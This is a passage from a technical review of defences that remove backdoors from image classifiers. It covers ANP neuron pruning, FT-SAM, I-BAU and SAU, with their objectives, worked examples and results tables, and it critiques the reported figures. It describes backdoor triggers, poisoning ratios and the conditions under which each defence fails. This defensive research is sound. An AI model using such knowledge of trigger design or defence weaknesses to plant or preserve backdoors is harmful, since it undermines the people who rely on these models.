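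In each training step, AWP alters the images and then takes one gradient step in the weight perturbation $v$ to raise the loss further. It computes the weight update at the perturbed weights and then subtracts $v$, so the finished network contains no perturbation. Training this way moves the network towards weights that still work when changed slightly. The procedure adds about 8% to the training time.

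On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, AWP raised the best accuracy on attacked test images from 27.22% to 30.71%. The gap was larger at the end of training, when accuracy was 30.28% with AWP and 20.82% without it. This fits a later finding in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, the loss of robustness on new images as adversarial training continues.

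Wu, Xia and Wang also tried random changes to the weights, which had to be about 200 times larger than AWP's changes to flatten the loss as much. Weight changes found by searching can therefore disrupt a network that tolerates random changes of the same size, and ANP also relies on this difference.

### Why backdoored networks fail sooner

Wu and Wang, two of the three researchers behind AWP, then applied this kind of search to networks that already had a backdoor. They perturbed whole neurons instead of single weights. Let $u$ be the outputs of the previous layer, and let neuron $k$ have weights $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, a constant that it adds to its weighted input. The perturbed neuron outputs

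$$h_k=\sigma\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k^\top u+(1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big),\qquad \delta_k,\xi_k\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon].$$

The activation function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The perturbation $\delta_k$ now rescales a neuron's weights rather than changing the image, and $\xi_k$ rescales its bias. With a budget $\epsilon$ of 0.4, the weights and bias can each grow or shrink by up to 40%. ResNet-18, the network in most of the tests, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are far fewer numbers to adjust than if each weight were perturbed separately.

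Wu and Wang trained three such networks on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets patch and one with the input-aware backdoor (IAB). For each, they spent 300 steps looking for the neuron perturbations that most raised the loss on clean images. At the same budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. They misclassified most of these images as the attacker's target class, although no image carried a trigger and the search objective was only to make the correct label less likely. The clean network's errors tended towards a different class.

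Wu and Wang attribute this to the dormant neurons that Liu and colleagues had found in backdoored networks. When such a neuron activates, the layers after it strongly raise the score for the target class. If a perturbation activates the neuron on a clean image, the network behaves as if the trigger were present.

Suppose such a neuron has a weighted input of −0.10 and a bias of 0.08, so the sum is −0.02 and ReLU outputs zero. With a budget of 0.4, the weighted input can shrink to −0.06 and the bias can grow to 0.112, giving an output of 0.052. If the bias were −0.08 instead, no permitted rescaling would make the sum positive. Wu and Wang remark that shrinking a negative weight or bias term also raises the output, but here it only brings the sum closer to zero, and ReLU still outputs zero. Only changes in earlier layers, which alter the neuron's input, can activate it. The search perturbs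 those layers too, so it may still succeed, but a neuron far from firing is harder to expose than one close to firing.

Class imbalance could also have explained the drift to the target class. The BadNets poisoning moved 5% of the images in every other class to the target class, which left 7,250 images there and 4,750 in each of the others. To check, Wu and Wang trained a clean network with the same imbalance, using extra, correctly labeled images for the larger class. Its error rate under perturbation was almost the same as that of the first clean network. A network with the striped clean-label trigger was trained on a balanced set, and most of its errors were still predictions of the target class. Both results indicate that the backdoor causes the sensitivity.

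### The ANP objective

ANP turns this sensitivity into a criterion for pruning. Each neuron's mask $m_k$ multiplies its weights, and ANP solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

$L$ is now the average loss on the clean set, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's parameters by that neuron's number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images, and the second keeps it stable when its neurons change. The trade-off $\alpha$ sets their relative importance. At Wu and Wang's usual value of 0.2, the worst-case loss counts four times as much as the clean loss.

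A network with two neurons shows how the terms work together. Let the margin for the true class be $2a-10b$, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Neuron $a$ detects a real feature of the image, has no bias, and outputs 1 on a clean input. Neuron $b$ belongs to the backdoor and outputs 0.15 on the same input, with 0.10 from its weights and 0.05 from its bias. The budget is 0.4.

| State of the network | Output of $a$ | Output of $b$ | Margin |
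|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No mask, no perturbation | 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| No mask, worst case | 0.6 | 0.21 | −0.9 |
| $b$ masked, no perturbation | 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| $b$ masked, worst case | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| $a$ masked, no perturbation | 0 | 0.15 | −1.5 |

The worst-case perturbation shrinks $a$ and enlarges $b$, which moves the margin from 0.5 to −0.9. Masking $b$ brings the worst-case margin back above zero. In that case $b$ still outputs 0.11 because ANP adds $\delta$ to the mask, so even with a mask of 0 the perturbation can let through 40% of the original weights. Those weights contribute 0.04, and the enlarged bias adds 0.07. Masking $a$ would make the network wrong on an ordinary image, and the clean loss prevents that.

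The mask protects against triggered images even though the defender never sees one. If the trigger raised the part of $b$ that comes from its weights to 1, the margin without the mask would fall to −8.5. Masking $b$ keeps its output at 0.05 for every image, so the trigger can no longer affect the answer through this neuron.

This example is easier than many real cases because $b$ is slightly active on clean images, so masking it also improves the clean margin. If $b$ output exactly zero on every clean image, masking it would not change the clean loss and could reduce the objective only through the worst-case term.

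### The algorithm and the final threshold

ANP starts with every mask at 1. For each batch of 128 clean images, it draws $\delta$ and $\xi$ at random from the permitted range, moves each entry by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the range. Half of the entries end up at the limit, and the others reach half of it on average. ANP then holds the perturbations fixed, takes a gradient step on the masks, and clips them to between 0 and 1. Wu and Wang run 2,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.2. In their printed algorithm, the line that should clip $\xi$ instead copies the values of $\delta$ into it, an error that implementers should correct.

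This is plain alternation, without I-BAU's hypergradient. Omitting the hypergradient does no harm when the worst perturbation lies at the edge of its range, as in the two-neuron example, because I-BAU's correction is wrong in that case.

In the last step, ANP makes the fractional masks binary, setting those of 0.2 or less to 0 and all others to 1. This returns a neuron with a mask of 0.3 to full strength, so the final network differs slightly from the one ANP optimised. The choice of threshold can therefore determine whether the repair works.

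ANP never retrains the weights that remain. It also keeps the biases of pruned neurons, because removing them would reduce accuracy further. A pruned neuron therefore still outputs a constant, which the defender can fold into the next layer's biases to make the network smaller.

### The change for batch normalisation

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a neuron's average output over a batch of images and divides by its spread. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread would undo ANP's perturbations. If the search multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by 1.4, the average and spread are also multiplied by 1.4, so the normalised output doesn't change.

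Wu and Wang therefore perturb the batch normalisation scale instead of the weights, and the shift instead of the bias. They also multiply the scale by the mask, but leave the shift unmasked. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually have no batch normalisation, so pruning them this way requires applying the mask elsewhere.

*TARE* (2026), a paper on the costs of backdoor defences, lists three of these details that affected the results when its researchers rebuilt ANP from the reference code. The mask must leave the shift unchanged, $\alpha$ must weight the clean loss and not the worst-case loss, and the code must draw new random perturbations before each round. Swapping the two loss weights would turn Wu and Wang's setting of 0.2 into 0.8, outside the range in which they found ANP reliable.

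### The test on six attacks

For their main test, Wu and Wang trained backdoored ResNet-18 networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and took 500 clean images from the rest. They repeated each repair five times. The six attacks were a BadNets checkerboard, a blended random-noise pattern, single-target and all-to-all versions of IAB, and two clean-label attacks. One of the clean-label attacks used stripes, while the other put checkerboards in the corners of images and made the images hard to classify so that the network would rely on the checkerboards.

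The strongest competing method was fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.02, which is high enough to change the network considerably. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Attack | Accuracy before | ASR before | Accuracy, ANP | ASR, ANP | Accuracy, strong fine-tuning | ASR, strong fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 93.73 | 99.97 | 90.20 | 0.45 | 87.23 | 2.95 |
| Blended noise | 94.82 | 100.00 | 93.44 | 0.46 | 88.98 | 10.20 |
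| IAB, one target | 93.89 | 98.49 | 92.62 | 0.88 | 84.85 | 1.70 |
| IAB, all-to-all | 94.10 | 92.88 | 92.79 | 0.86 | 83.77 | 1.83 |
| Clean-label checkerboards | 93.78 | 99.94 | 92.67 | 3.98 | 88.25 | 1.17 |
| Clean-label stripes | 93.64 | 94.26 | 93.40 | 0.28 | 88.63 | 0.39 |

On average, ANP lowered the ASR by 96.44 percentage points and accuracy by 1.47. Strong fine-tuning lowered the ASR by 94.55 points and accuracy by 7.04, so ANP's advantage is mostly in accuracy. Halving the fine-tuning learning rate reduced the accuracy loss to 3.53 points, but the average ASR reduction also fell, to 85.24 points.

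ANP's results also varied less on one attack, blended noise. Strong fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 10.20%, with a standard deviation of 20.64 points over the five runs, while ANP's standard deviation was 0.23 points. Four runs near 1% and one near 47% would produce the fine-tuning figures.

Fine-pruning lost only 2.00 points of accuracy but lowered the ASR by 76.33 points. It ranks neurons by their activity on clean images, which can't distinguish a neuron that responds only to the trigger from one that does nothing. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the first neurons pruned affected neither clean nor triggered images, and the ASR fell only after 68% to 82% of the last convolutional layer had been removed. ANP removed about 5% of the neurons in ResNet-18, from all layers. Activating a useless neuron doesn't raise the loss, so pruning it wouldn't help ANP lower the loss.

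The repair took about four minutes, compared with a minute and a half for fine-tuning. Each round requires an extra pass through the network to compute the perturbations.

### The perturbation budget

Wu and Wang tested whether the perturbations are necessary by setting $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the worst-case term. Against BadNets, the ASR of the masked network stayed high throughout the optimisation, and no mask came close to zero. Pruning the 5% of neurons with the smallest masks still lowered the ASR, so the clean loss alone gives some information about the backdoor. But pruning further soon damaged accuracy, because useful neurons were mixed in with the backdoor neurons. With perturbations, pruning reduced accuracy much less.

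Against BadNets, ANP worked with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.6 and $\epsilon$ between 0.2 and 0.7. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the ASR was 7.45%. Very large values of $\epsilon$ lowered accuracy because the optimisation converged poorly and ANP pruned neurons that the network needed.

A more careful search does not always help. For the attack with blended noise, Wu and Wang varied the number of gradient steps that ANP takes to find the worst perturbation:

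| Steps | ASR, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Neurons pruned, $\epsilon=0.1$ | ASR, $\epsilon=0.4$ | Neurons pruned, $\epsilon=0.4$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 65.19% | 159 | 0.46% | 233 |
| 2 | 13.40% | 188 | 1.30% | 239 |
| 5 | 1.06% | 235 | 5.30% | 281 |
| 10 | 0.90% | 259 | 31.34% | 296 |

Extra steps improve the repair with the small budget, but with the large one, ten steps lead ANP to prune more neurons but leave a much higher ASR. According to Wu and Wang, a strong search with a large budget makes too many neurons look suspicious, so the backdoor neurons no longer stand out.

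This result fits poorly with the minimax view of ANP. If the aim were to solve the inner problem, ten steps should beat one at either budget. ANP works because moderate perturbations disrupt the backdoor before they disrupt much else, and a perturbation that is too strong removes this difference. Accuracy rose from 93.44% to 94.28% as the ASR went up, so a defender who relied on accuracy would have chosen the worse repair.

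### The threshold

Wu and Wang prune by a threshold on the masks instead of removing a fixed share of neurons, because the right share depends on the network. In ResNet-18, the ASR was low only after about 5% of the neurons were pruned. MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, lost much of its accuracy when more than 5% were pruned. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave high accuracy and a low ASR in ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. MobileNet-V2 also needed a smaller perturbation budget of 0.2, since the masks didn't converge at 0.4.

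Other groups have found 0.2 less dependable. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, raised the threshold to 0.4 because the recommended value failed to remove backdoors. In the tests for *TARE*, a fixed threshold led to a collapse in two of eight backdoor installations. *TARE* therefore mainly uses a rule from the BackdoorBench library, which is to prune as many neurons as possible while accuracy on the defender's own images stays within a set margin, here two points.

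Unlike tuning by ASR, that rule requires no triggered images. However, it only limits how much accuracy the repair loses. If the backdoor's neurons have middling mask values, pruning may lose the allowed two points of accuracy before it reaches them.

### The size of the clean set

ANP's small number of masks should let it work with little data, and Wu and Wang tested this with clean sets of three sizes. These are averages over the six attacks:

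| Clean images | Accuracy, ANP | ASR, ANP | Accuracy, strong fine-tuning | ASR, strong fine-tuning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 93.48% | 1.92% | 85.28% | 1.74% |
| 500 | 92.52% | 1.15% | 86.95% | 3.04% |
| 50 | 87.54% | 2.08% | 79.51% | 24.19% |

With 50 images, ANP still removes nearly all of the backdoor behaviour, but the small sample lowers accuracy by more than six points from its original level. Strong fine-tuning on the same number of images leaves the ASR for blended noise at 99.99%.

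Wu and Wang state that ANP always brings the ASR below 5%, but with 50 images the ASR for blended noise was 5.70%, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points. For BadNets, they report the same ASR and standard deviation with 50 images as with 500, which may be a copying error. The tests cover only ResNet-18, and smaller networks have fewer neurons that can be pruned without hurting accuracy.

After only 20 rounds of optimizing the masks on 500 images, pruning the 4% of neurons with the smallest mask values cut the ASR of BadNets to 6.28%, though accuracy was 86.65%. Results after 100 rounds were close to those after 2,000, but the 2,000-round run had to prune about one percentage point more of the neurons before the ASR fell. Wu and Wang suspect that later rounds also give small masks to sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor, which clean networks have too.

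Pruning works better in some layers than in others. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer cut the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. When Wu and Wang restricted ANP to the fully connected layer, it removed 150 neurons and still did worse, with an ASR of 4.42% and an accuracy of 92.48%. They suggest that a simple trigger is mostly detected in early layers. Fine-pruning, which prunes only the last convolutional layer, would miss such a backdoor.

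### Retraining instead of masking: FT-SAM

Masks can only switch neurons off, whereas Zhu and colleagues' FT-SAM searches for a worst-case change to the weights and then retrains all of them. It combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing technique for finding weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

Zhu and colleagues first asked why ordinary fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors. After 100 epochs, or passes through the clean set, the ASR of a network backdoored with a blended trigger had fallen only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The network already fitted the clean images, so the gradients were tiny and the weights hardly moved. The gradients were no larger for the neurons that reacted most to the trigger than for the others, although those neurons tended to have large weights.

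FT-SAM uses this pattern in its objective:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}v\|_2\le\rho}\ L(w+v),\qquad T_w=\operatorname{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|).$$

The matrix $T_w$ measures each change relative to the size of its weight, so large weights can move further. Approximating the loss by a straight line gives the worst change directly:

$$v=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\nabla L(w)}{\|T_w\nabla L(w)\|_2}.$$

If two weights have the same gradient and one is ten times larger, the larger weight's perturbation is a hundred times larger. FT-SAM computes the gradient at $w+v$ and uses it to update the original $w$, much as AWP does, but with clean images instead of adversarial ones. The perturbation moves the network to a point where its loss on clean images is no longer low, so the gradient is large enough to change the weights. In the tests, the neurons with the largest weights shrank the most.

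Shrinking weights isn't enough by itself. Zhu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with a plain penalty on large weights. At one strength, it lowered the ASR of the blended trigger to 1.24% but reduced accuracy by four points. At five times that strength, accuracy fell to 28.44%. The relative limit on $v$ helps but isn't essential. Without it, FT-SAM's average ASR over ten attacks was 4.19% instead of 2.47%, and accuracy was about one point lower.

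Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-18 variant with a clean set of 5% of the training data. Tiny ImageNet is a set of somewhat larger pictures in 200 classes. Each cell gives average accuracy and then average ASR, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | GTSRB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No repair | 91.24 / 95.71 | 56.35 / 89.64 | 97.35 / 97.71 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.83 / 38.81 | 55.75 / 41.76 | 98.09 / 62.43 |
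| ANP | 90.80 / 30.12 | 42.27 / 14.05 | 97.45 / 49.52 |
| I-BAU | 88.19 / 5.73 | 52.42 / 60.54 | 93.72 / 6.44 |
| FT-SAM | 92.10 / 2.47 | 52.18 / 1.16 | 97.02 / 0.57 |

The group that developed FT-SAM ran these tests itself and chose $\rho$ for each dataset (2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for the other two). Still, FT-SAM's ASR is much lower than that of the other methods. With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, its ASR stayed below 5% for all ten attacks. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares its method with eight others, including FT-SAM and ANP.

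ANP did far worse in Zhu and colleagues' tests than in Wu and Wang's. Against the striped clean-label trigger on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 97.24%, while Wu and Wang report 0.28%. The larger number of poisoned images may help explain the difference. Wu and Wang put stripes on 80% of the target class, while Zhu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole training set, which is the size of one CIFAR-10 class. Their training set can have contained hardly any target-class images without stripes, so the network may have used the same neurons for the class and the trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because ANP did remove another clean-label backdoor at the same poison ratio.

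Zhu and colleagues also retrained networks that ANP had already pruned. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes raised the ASR. For a trigger designed to leave few traces in the image's frequencies, the ASR rose from 26.38% to 63.33%, so the pruned network must have kept part of the backdoor in a form that training could revive. FT-SAM lowered the ASR to 4.00% on the same pruned network. However, the masks added little when the defender was willing to retrain the weights. Over the eight attacks in this test, ANP followed by FT-SAM left an average ASR of 1.99%, compared with 2.44% for FT-SAM alone, and reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points more.

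## Whether one universal perturbation can stand for every trigger

I-BAU's single perturbation can exactly reproduce stripes laid over a photograph, but not triggers that change each image differently. A warp is one such trigger, because bending a picture of a ship changes different pixel values than bending a picture of a dog. Another is the input-aware backdoor (IAB), whose pattern differs from image to image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that I-BAU therefore has no guarantee against such triggers. Their method, SAU, searches for a separate change to each image.

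Zeng and colleagues concede that their formula treats a trigger as something added to the input, and they defend it with experiments rather than a proof.

### I-BAU's results on non-additive triggers

The reply consists of four attacks on CIFAR-10, with these results in percentages:

| Attack | Accuracy, before → after I-BAU | ASR, before → after I-BAU |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic replacement | 83.82 → 82.12 | 100 → 0 |
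| WaNet (warping) | 94.36 → 92.86 | 99.62 → 10.80 |
| IAB (input-dependent) | 87.28 → 86.46 | 99.20 → 9.58 |
| Hidden trigger | 73.41 → 84.06 | 89.00 → 0.23 |

Results on two of the four attacks do little to settle the dispute. In semantic replacement, the attacker swaps the whole image for the same picture of Hello Kitty every time, so the ASR depends on a single prediction and can only be 0% or 100%. In the hidden-trigger attack, adversarial noise disguises the poisoned training images, but at test time the attacker pastes on an ordinary patch, which suits I-BAU well. This attack reached an ASR of only 18.30% with its original settings, so Zeng and colleagues had to strengthen it. I-BAU then took 90 rounds to reduce the ASR to 0.23%.

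WaNet and IAB are the relevant cases, and I-BAU brought the attack success rates of both close to the chance level of 10%. Zeng and colleagues did not run any other repair on these models as a control, so some or all of the improvement may come from retraining on clean images. In Wei and colleagues' tests on the same type of network, fine-pruning, which does not search for a trigger, cut the success rate of IAB to 0.04% and of WaNet to 1.09%. With half as much poisoned data, it left them at 52.74% and 26.10%, so these backdoors are not always this easy to remove. Still, I-BAU could have removed them without finding any single vector that imitates their triggers.

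### Bounding the backdoor risk

SAU treats a trigger's effect on each image as an added perturbation. If $g(x)$ is the triggered version of a clean image $x$, that perturbation is $g(x)-x$, whether the attacker pasted a patch, blended in a pattern or warped the image. SAU's key assumption is that, for every clean image, $g(x)-x$ lies in $S$, the set of perturbations that the defender's search may use.

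The backdoor risk $R_{bd}$ is the ASR measured on the clean set, which is the share of images outside the target class that the repaired model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. The adversarial risk $R_{adv}$ is the share of the same images that the model misclassifies under at least one perturbation in $S$. Under the assumption, a trigger that works on an image is one of those perturbations, so $R_{bd}\le R_{adv}$.

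The adversarial risk is only a loose upper bound on the backdoor risk, so a defender who lowers the first can't count on the second falling with it. The bound includes errors that don't serve the attacker, such as classifying a dog as a cat when the attacker's target is "aeroplane". When Wei and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training on a backdoored model, the two risks stayed far apart, the backdoor risk fluctuated, and accuracy fell considerably.

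SAU tightens the bound by using the original backdoored model, which the defender already has. The table shows the predictions of the original and repaired models for four altered inputs, with "aeroplane" as the target. The last column gives SAU's loss for each input, which depends on how much probability the repaired model assigns to the original model's wrong answer. The probabilities are invented.

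| Altered input | Original model | Repaired model | Type | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dog with the white square | aeroplane | aeroplane | I: both models make the same mistake | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| Ship with noise | ship | lorry | II: only the repaired model is wrong | – | 0 |
| Horse with noise | aeroplane | deer | III: the models make different mistakes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cat with noise | dog | dog | I: both models make the same mistake | 0.60 | 0.92 |

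Type I inputs are shared adversarial examples, and only they matter for removal. Suppose a trigger makes the original model classify an image as "aeroplane". If the repaired model also outputs "aeroplane", the backdoor has survived and the image is a shared example. Any other output means the attack has failed. The ship can't be a successful triggered image, because the original model classified it correctly.

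The reverse doesn't hold. Both models mistake the cat for a dog because of an ordinary weakness, so some of SAU's training will go toward mistakes unrelated to the backdoor. The attack on the horse fails, but the model still gets the image wrong, so a failed attack doesn't always mean a good repair.

Write $h_\theta(x)$ and $h_0(x)$ for the classes that the repaired and original models predict, $D$ for the clean images outside the target class, and $D_s$ for those on which the trigger worked originally. The tighter quantity is

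$$R_{sub}=\frac{1}{|D|}\Big[\sum_{x\in D_s}\max_{\epsilon\in S}\mathbb{I}\big(h_\theta(x+\epsilon)=h_0(x+\epsilon)\neq y\big)+\sum_{x\in D\setminus D_s}\max_{\epsilon\in S}\mathbb{I}\big(h_\theta(x+\epsilon)\neq y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For images in $D_s$ it counts only shared mistakes. For the rest it counts every mistake, because a careless repair might make the trigger start working on them. Wei and colleagues prove that $R_{bd}\le R_{sub}\le R_{adv}$.

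The defender knows neither the target nor $D_s$, so SAU counts shared mistakes over the whole clean set and calls the result $R_{share}$. That loosens the guarantee somewhat. With ten equally common classes and an original ASR of $A$, the calculations in the paper's appendix imply

$$R_{bd}\le\tfrac{10}{9}R_{share}+(1-A).$$

If the trigger worked 98% of the time before the repair, even a shared risk of zero permits an ASR of 2%, which is small. However, the guarantee covers only the clean set, so it doesn't show how well the repair carries over to new images.

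### The bi-level objective and the algorithm

Counts of mistakes have no useful gradients, so SAU replaces them with smooth losses:

$$\min_\theta\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\lambda_1L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\lambda_2L_{un}(x_i+\epsilon_i^*)\Big],\qquad
\epsilon_i^*=\arg\max_{\epsilon\in S}\big[\lambda_3L_{adv}(x_i+\epsilon)+\lambda_4L_{share}(x_i+\epsilon)\big].$$

$L_{adv}$ is the average of the two models' losses on the correct label, so raising it pushes both toward wrong answers. $L_{share}$ is minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' predicted probabilities are, so raising it brings those probabilities closer together. The unlearning loss $L_{un}$ is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the repaired model gives to the original model's wrong answer. It is zero if the original model was right.

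The procedure for each batch of clean images is short:

1. Take five gradient steps on a separate $\epsilon_i$ for each image to raise the inner objective, keeping every pixel value within 0.2 of where it started.
2. Run the altered images through a frozen copy of the original model and note its answers.
3. Update the repaired model to classify the unaltered images correctly and to avoid the frozen copy's wrong answers on the altered ones.

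The two models start out identical, so the search is at first an ordinary attack on the backdoored model. The agreement term begins to matter only as the models diverge.

SAU solves a bi-level problem rather than a minimax problem, since its inner and outer steps have different objectives. In I-BAU the indirect term of the gradient vanishes when the search reaches its exact maximum, but in SAU it need not, because the perturbation that maximises the inner objective isn't a stationary point of the outer one. SAU omits the term anyway and alternates between the two steps.

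An ablation on Tiny ImageNet separates the two halves of the method. Wei and colleagues replaced the shared search, the shared unlearning loss, or both with their counterparts from ordinary adversarial training. Each cell gives accuracy and then ASR, in percent:

| Search | Unlearning | BadNets | Blended | Smooth trigger |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared | Shared | 50.60 / 0.27 | 51.47 / 0.02 | 51.31 / 0.72 |
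| Shared | Ordinary | 37.21 / 0.30 | 38.35 / 1.77 | 36.68 / 0.17 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 53.05 / 28.57 | 53.16 / 69.22 | 52.57 / 68.65 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.66 / 2.48 | 46.39 / 38.03 | 46.69 / 13.68 |

The shared search removes the backdoor, and the shared unlearning loss preserves accuracy. Combining the ordinary search with the shared loss works worst, probably because the ordinary search finds many examples that mislead only the repaired model, and the shared loss doesn't count those.

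### SAU against I-BAU by dataset and network

For the main comparison, Wei and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training data and used two networks, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19. They took the attacks and the rival defences from BackdoorBench with its recommended settings, apart from a different threshold for ANP. As in Wu and Wang's tests, the ideal ASR is close to zero. Each cell below gives the ASR after I-BAU and then after SAU, in percent:

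| Dataset and network | Poison ratio | BadNets | Blended | Input-aware | Smooth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 1.21 / 1.53 | 13.99 / 6.14 | 63.36 / 1.27 | 21.83 / 4.18 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 10% | 25.72 / 0.08 | 59.86 / 1.32 | 26.22 / 12.49 | 79.10 / 6.43 |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 0.02 / 0.01 | 86.45 / 3.41 | 1.94 / 0.01 | 17.30 / 0.37 |
| GTSRB, VGG19 | 10% | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 1.79 | 10.06 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.02 |
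| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 98.31 / 0.53 | 92.96 / 0.06 | 56.12 / 0.33 | 88.04 / 0.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 10% | 100 / 0.06 | 98.88 / 0.01 | 58.66 / 6.94 | 86.89 / 15.46 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 5% | 99.90 / 0.00 | 95.89 / 0.01 | 84.46 / 0.06 | 85.21 / 28.83 |

SAU is by far the more consistent of the two, but it also fails in some settings. With 5% poisoning, the striped trigger still had an ASR of 73.47% on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, and the smooth trigger had 44.27% on Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18. SAU also needs a reasonably large clean set to preserve accuracy. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.24% with 2,500 clean images, 83.04% with 500 and 67.86% with 50, although the ASR stayed below 3% throughout.

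These results support the objection to a universal perturbation less than one would expect. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 and 5% poisoning, I-BAU did worst against the blended trigger (35.89%) and the smooth one (34.61%). Wei and colleagues list the smooth trigger among the sample-specific ones, but they also describe it as a filtered universal perturbation, which is what I-BAU looks for. On the same network, I-BAU left IAB at 7.63%, WaNet at 4.24%, and SSBA, an attack that hides a different pattern in each image, at 3.86%. If the universal form were the main obstacle, I-BAU should have done worst on these three. The 63.36% for IAB with 10% poisoning does fit the objection, but IAB fell to 9.58% in Zeng and colleagues' own test on the same type of network. I-BAU's success seems to depend heavily on the particular model it has to repair.

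### Why I-BAU left BadNets at 99.9%

On Tiny ImageNet with VGG19 and 5% poisoning, I-BAU left the BadNets attack success rate at 99.90%, while SAU reduced it to 0.00%. Variation in the trigger from image to image can't explain I-BAU's failure, because BadNets uses a small fixed patch, the kind of trigger that one universal perturbation represents best.

Zeng and colleagues had used a smaller VGG network and, in their main tests, a poison ratio of 20%. The lower poison ratio doesn't explain the failure, because I-BAU did no better on Tiny ImageNet at 10%. VGG19 isn't enough to explain it either, because I-BAU repaired that network on GTSRB. These failures were all on Tiny ImageNet, including with PreAct-ResNet18.

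A clean set of 5,000 images contains only 25 per class on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 500 on CIFAR-10. The VGG19 model classified only 45.40% of clean images correctly before any repair. A model this inaccurate probably has many ordinary weaknesses that I-BAU's search could find instead of the backdoor. I-BAU's bound on the size of the perturbation may also have been too tight. A white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background has size 5.2, well inside the bound of 10 that Zeng and colleagues used for small pictures. If the patch doubles in width along with the picture, its size rises to 10.4, which exceeds that bound. Or the method may have needed more rounds.

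In the ablation, ordinary adversarial training, with a separate change for each image, lowered the BadNets attack success rate to 2.48% on Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, where I-BAU left it at 98.31%. The clean images therefore held enough information to find the weakness. Searching image by image may be easier even when the trigger is fixed, which would be a practical argument for SAU, separate from the one about unusual triggers. But the two runs also differed in their bounds and in how they computed gradients.

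SAU reduced the attack success rate to 0.00%, but the repaired model classified only 6.27% of patched images correctly, compared with 39.95% of clean images. The attacker can no longer choose the model's answer but can still make it wrong most of the time. This can happen because SAU's unlearning loss penalizes the repaired model only for repeating the original model's wrong answer. With PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% poisoning, accuracy was nearly the same on clean images (51.52%) and patched ones (51.15%).

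### Does the trigger have to lie inside the search?

Wei and colleagues assume that the trigger changes an image no more than SAU's perturbations are allowed to. They call this assumption mild because attackers want triggers that people don't notice, but a large or bright patch easily violates it. On a scale from 0 to 1, SAU can change each pixel value by up to 0.2, and a white patch changes it by more than that wherever the original image is darker than 0.8. The BadNets trigger therefore violates the assumption on many images, but SAU still removed it. The blended trigger satisfies the assumption because replacing a fifth of each pixel's value changes it by at most 0.2.

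SAU failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, and Wei and colleagues blame the size of the warp. WaNet changes the most affected pixel by 0.348 on average on Tiny ImageNet, well beyond SAU's limit of 0.2, compared with 0.172 on CIFAR-10. But another of their tests makes this explanation doubtful. When they halved the limit to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, WaNet exceeded it by about the same factor as on Tiny ImageNet, yet SAU still cut the ASR to 3.12%.

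The search apparently doesn't have to contain the attacker's trigger, only something that activates the same backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) supports this from the attacker's side, using gradients to find substitute triggers. Against input-aware backdoors, these substitutes were weak when the permitted change was small but reached a high ASR when it was larger. This also supports I-BAU, since a vector that differs from the trigger may still work in its place. It also means that neither method's theorem explains its success, and that the bound on backdoor risk may not hold for the triggers in question.

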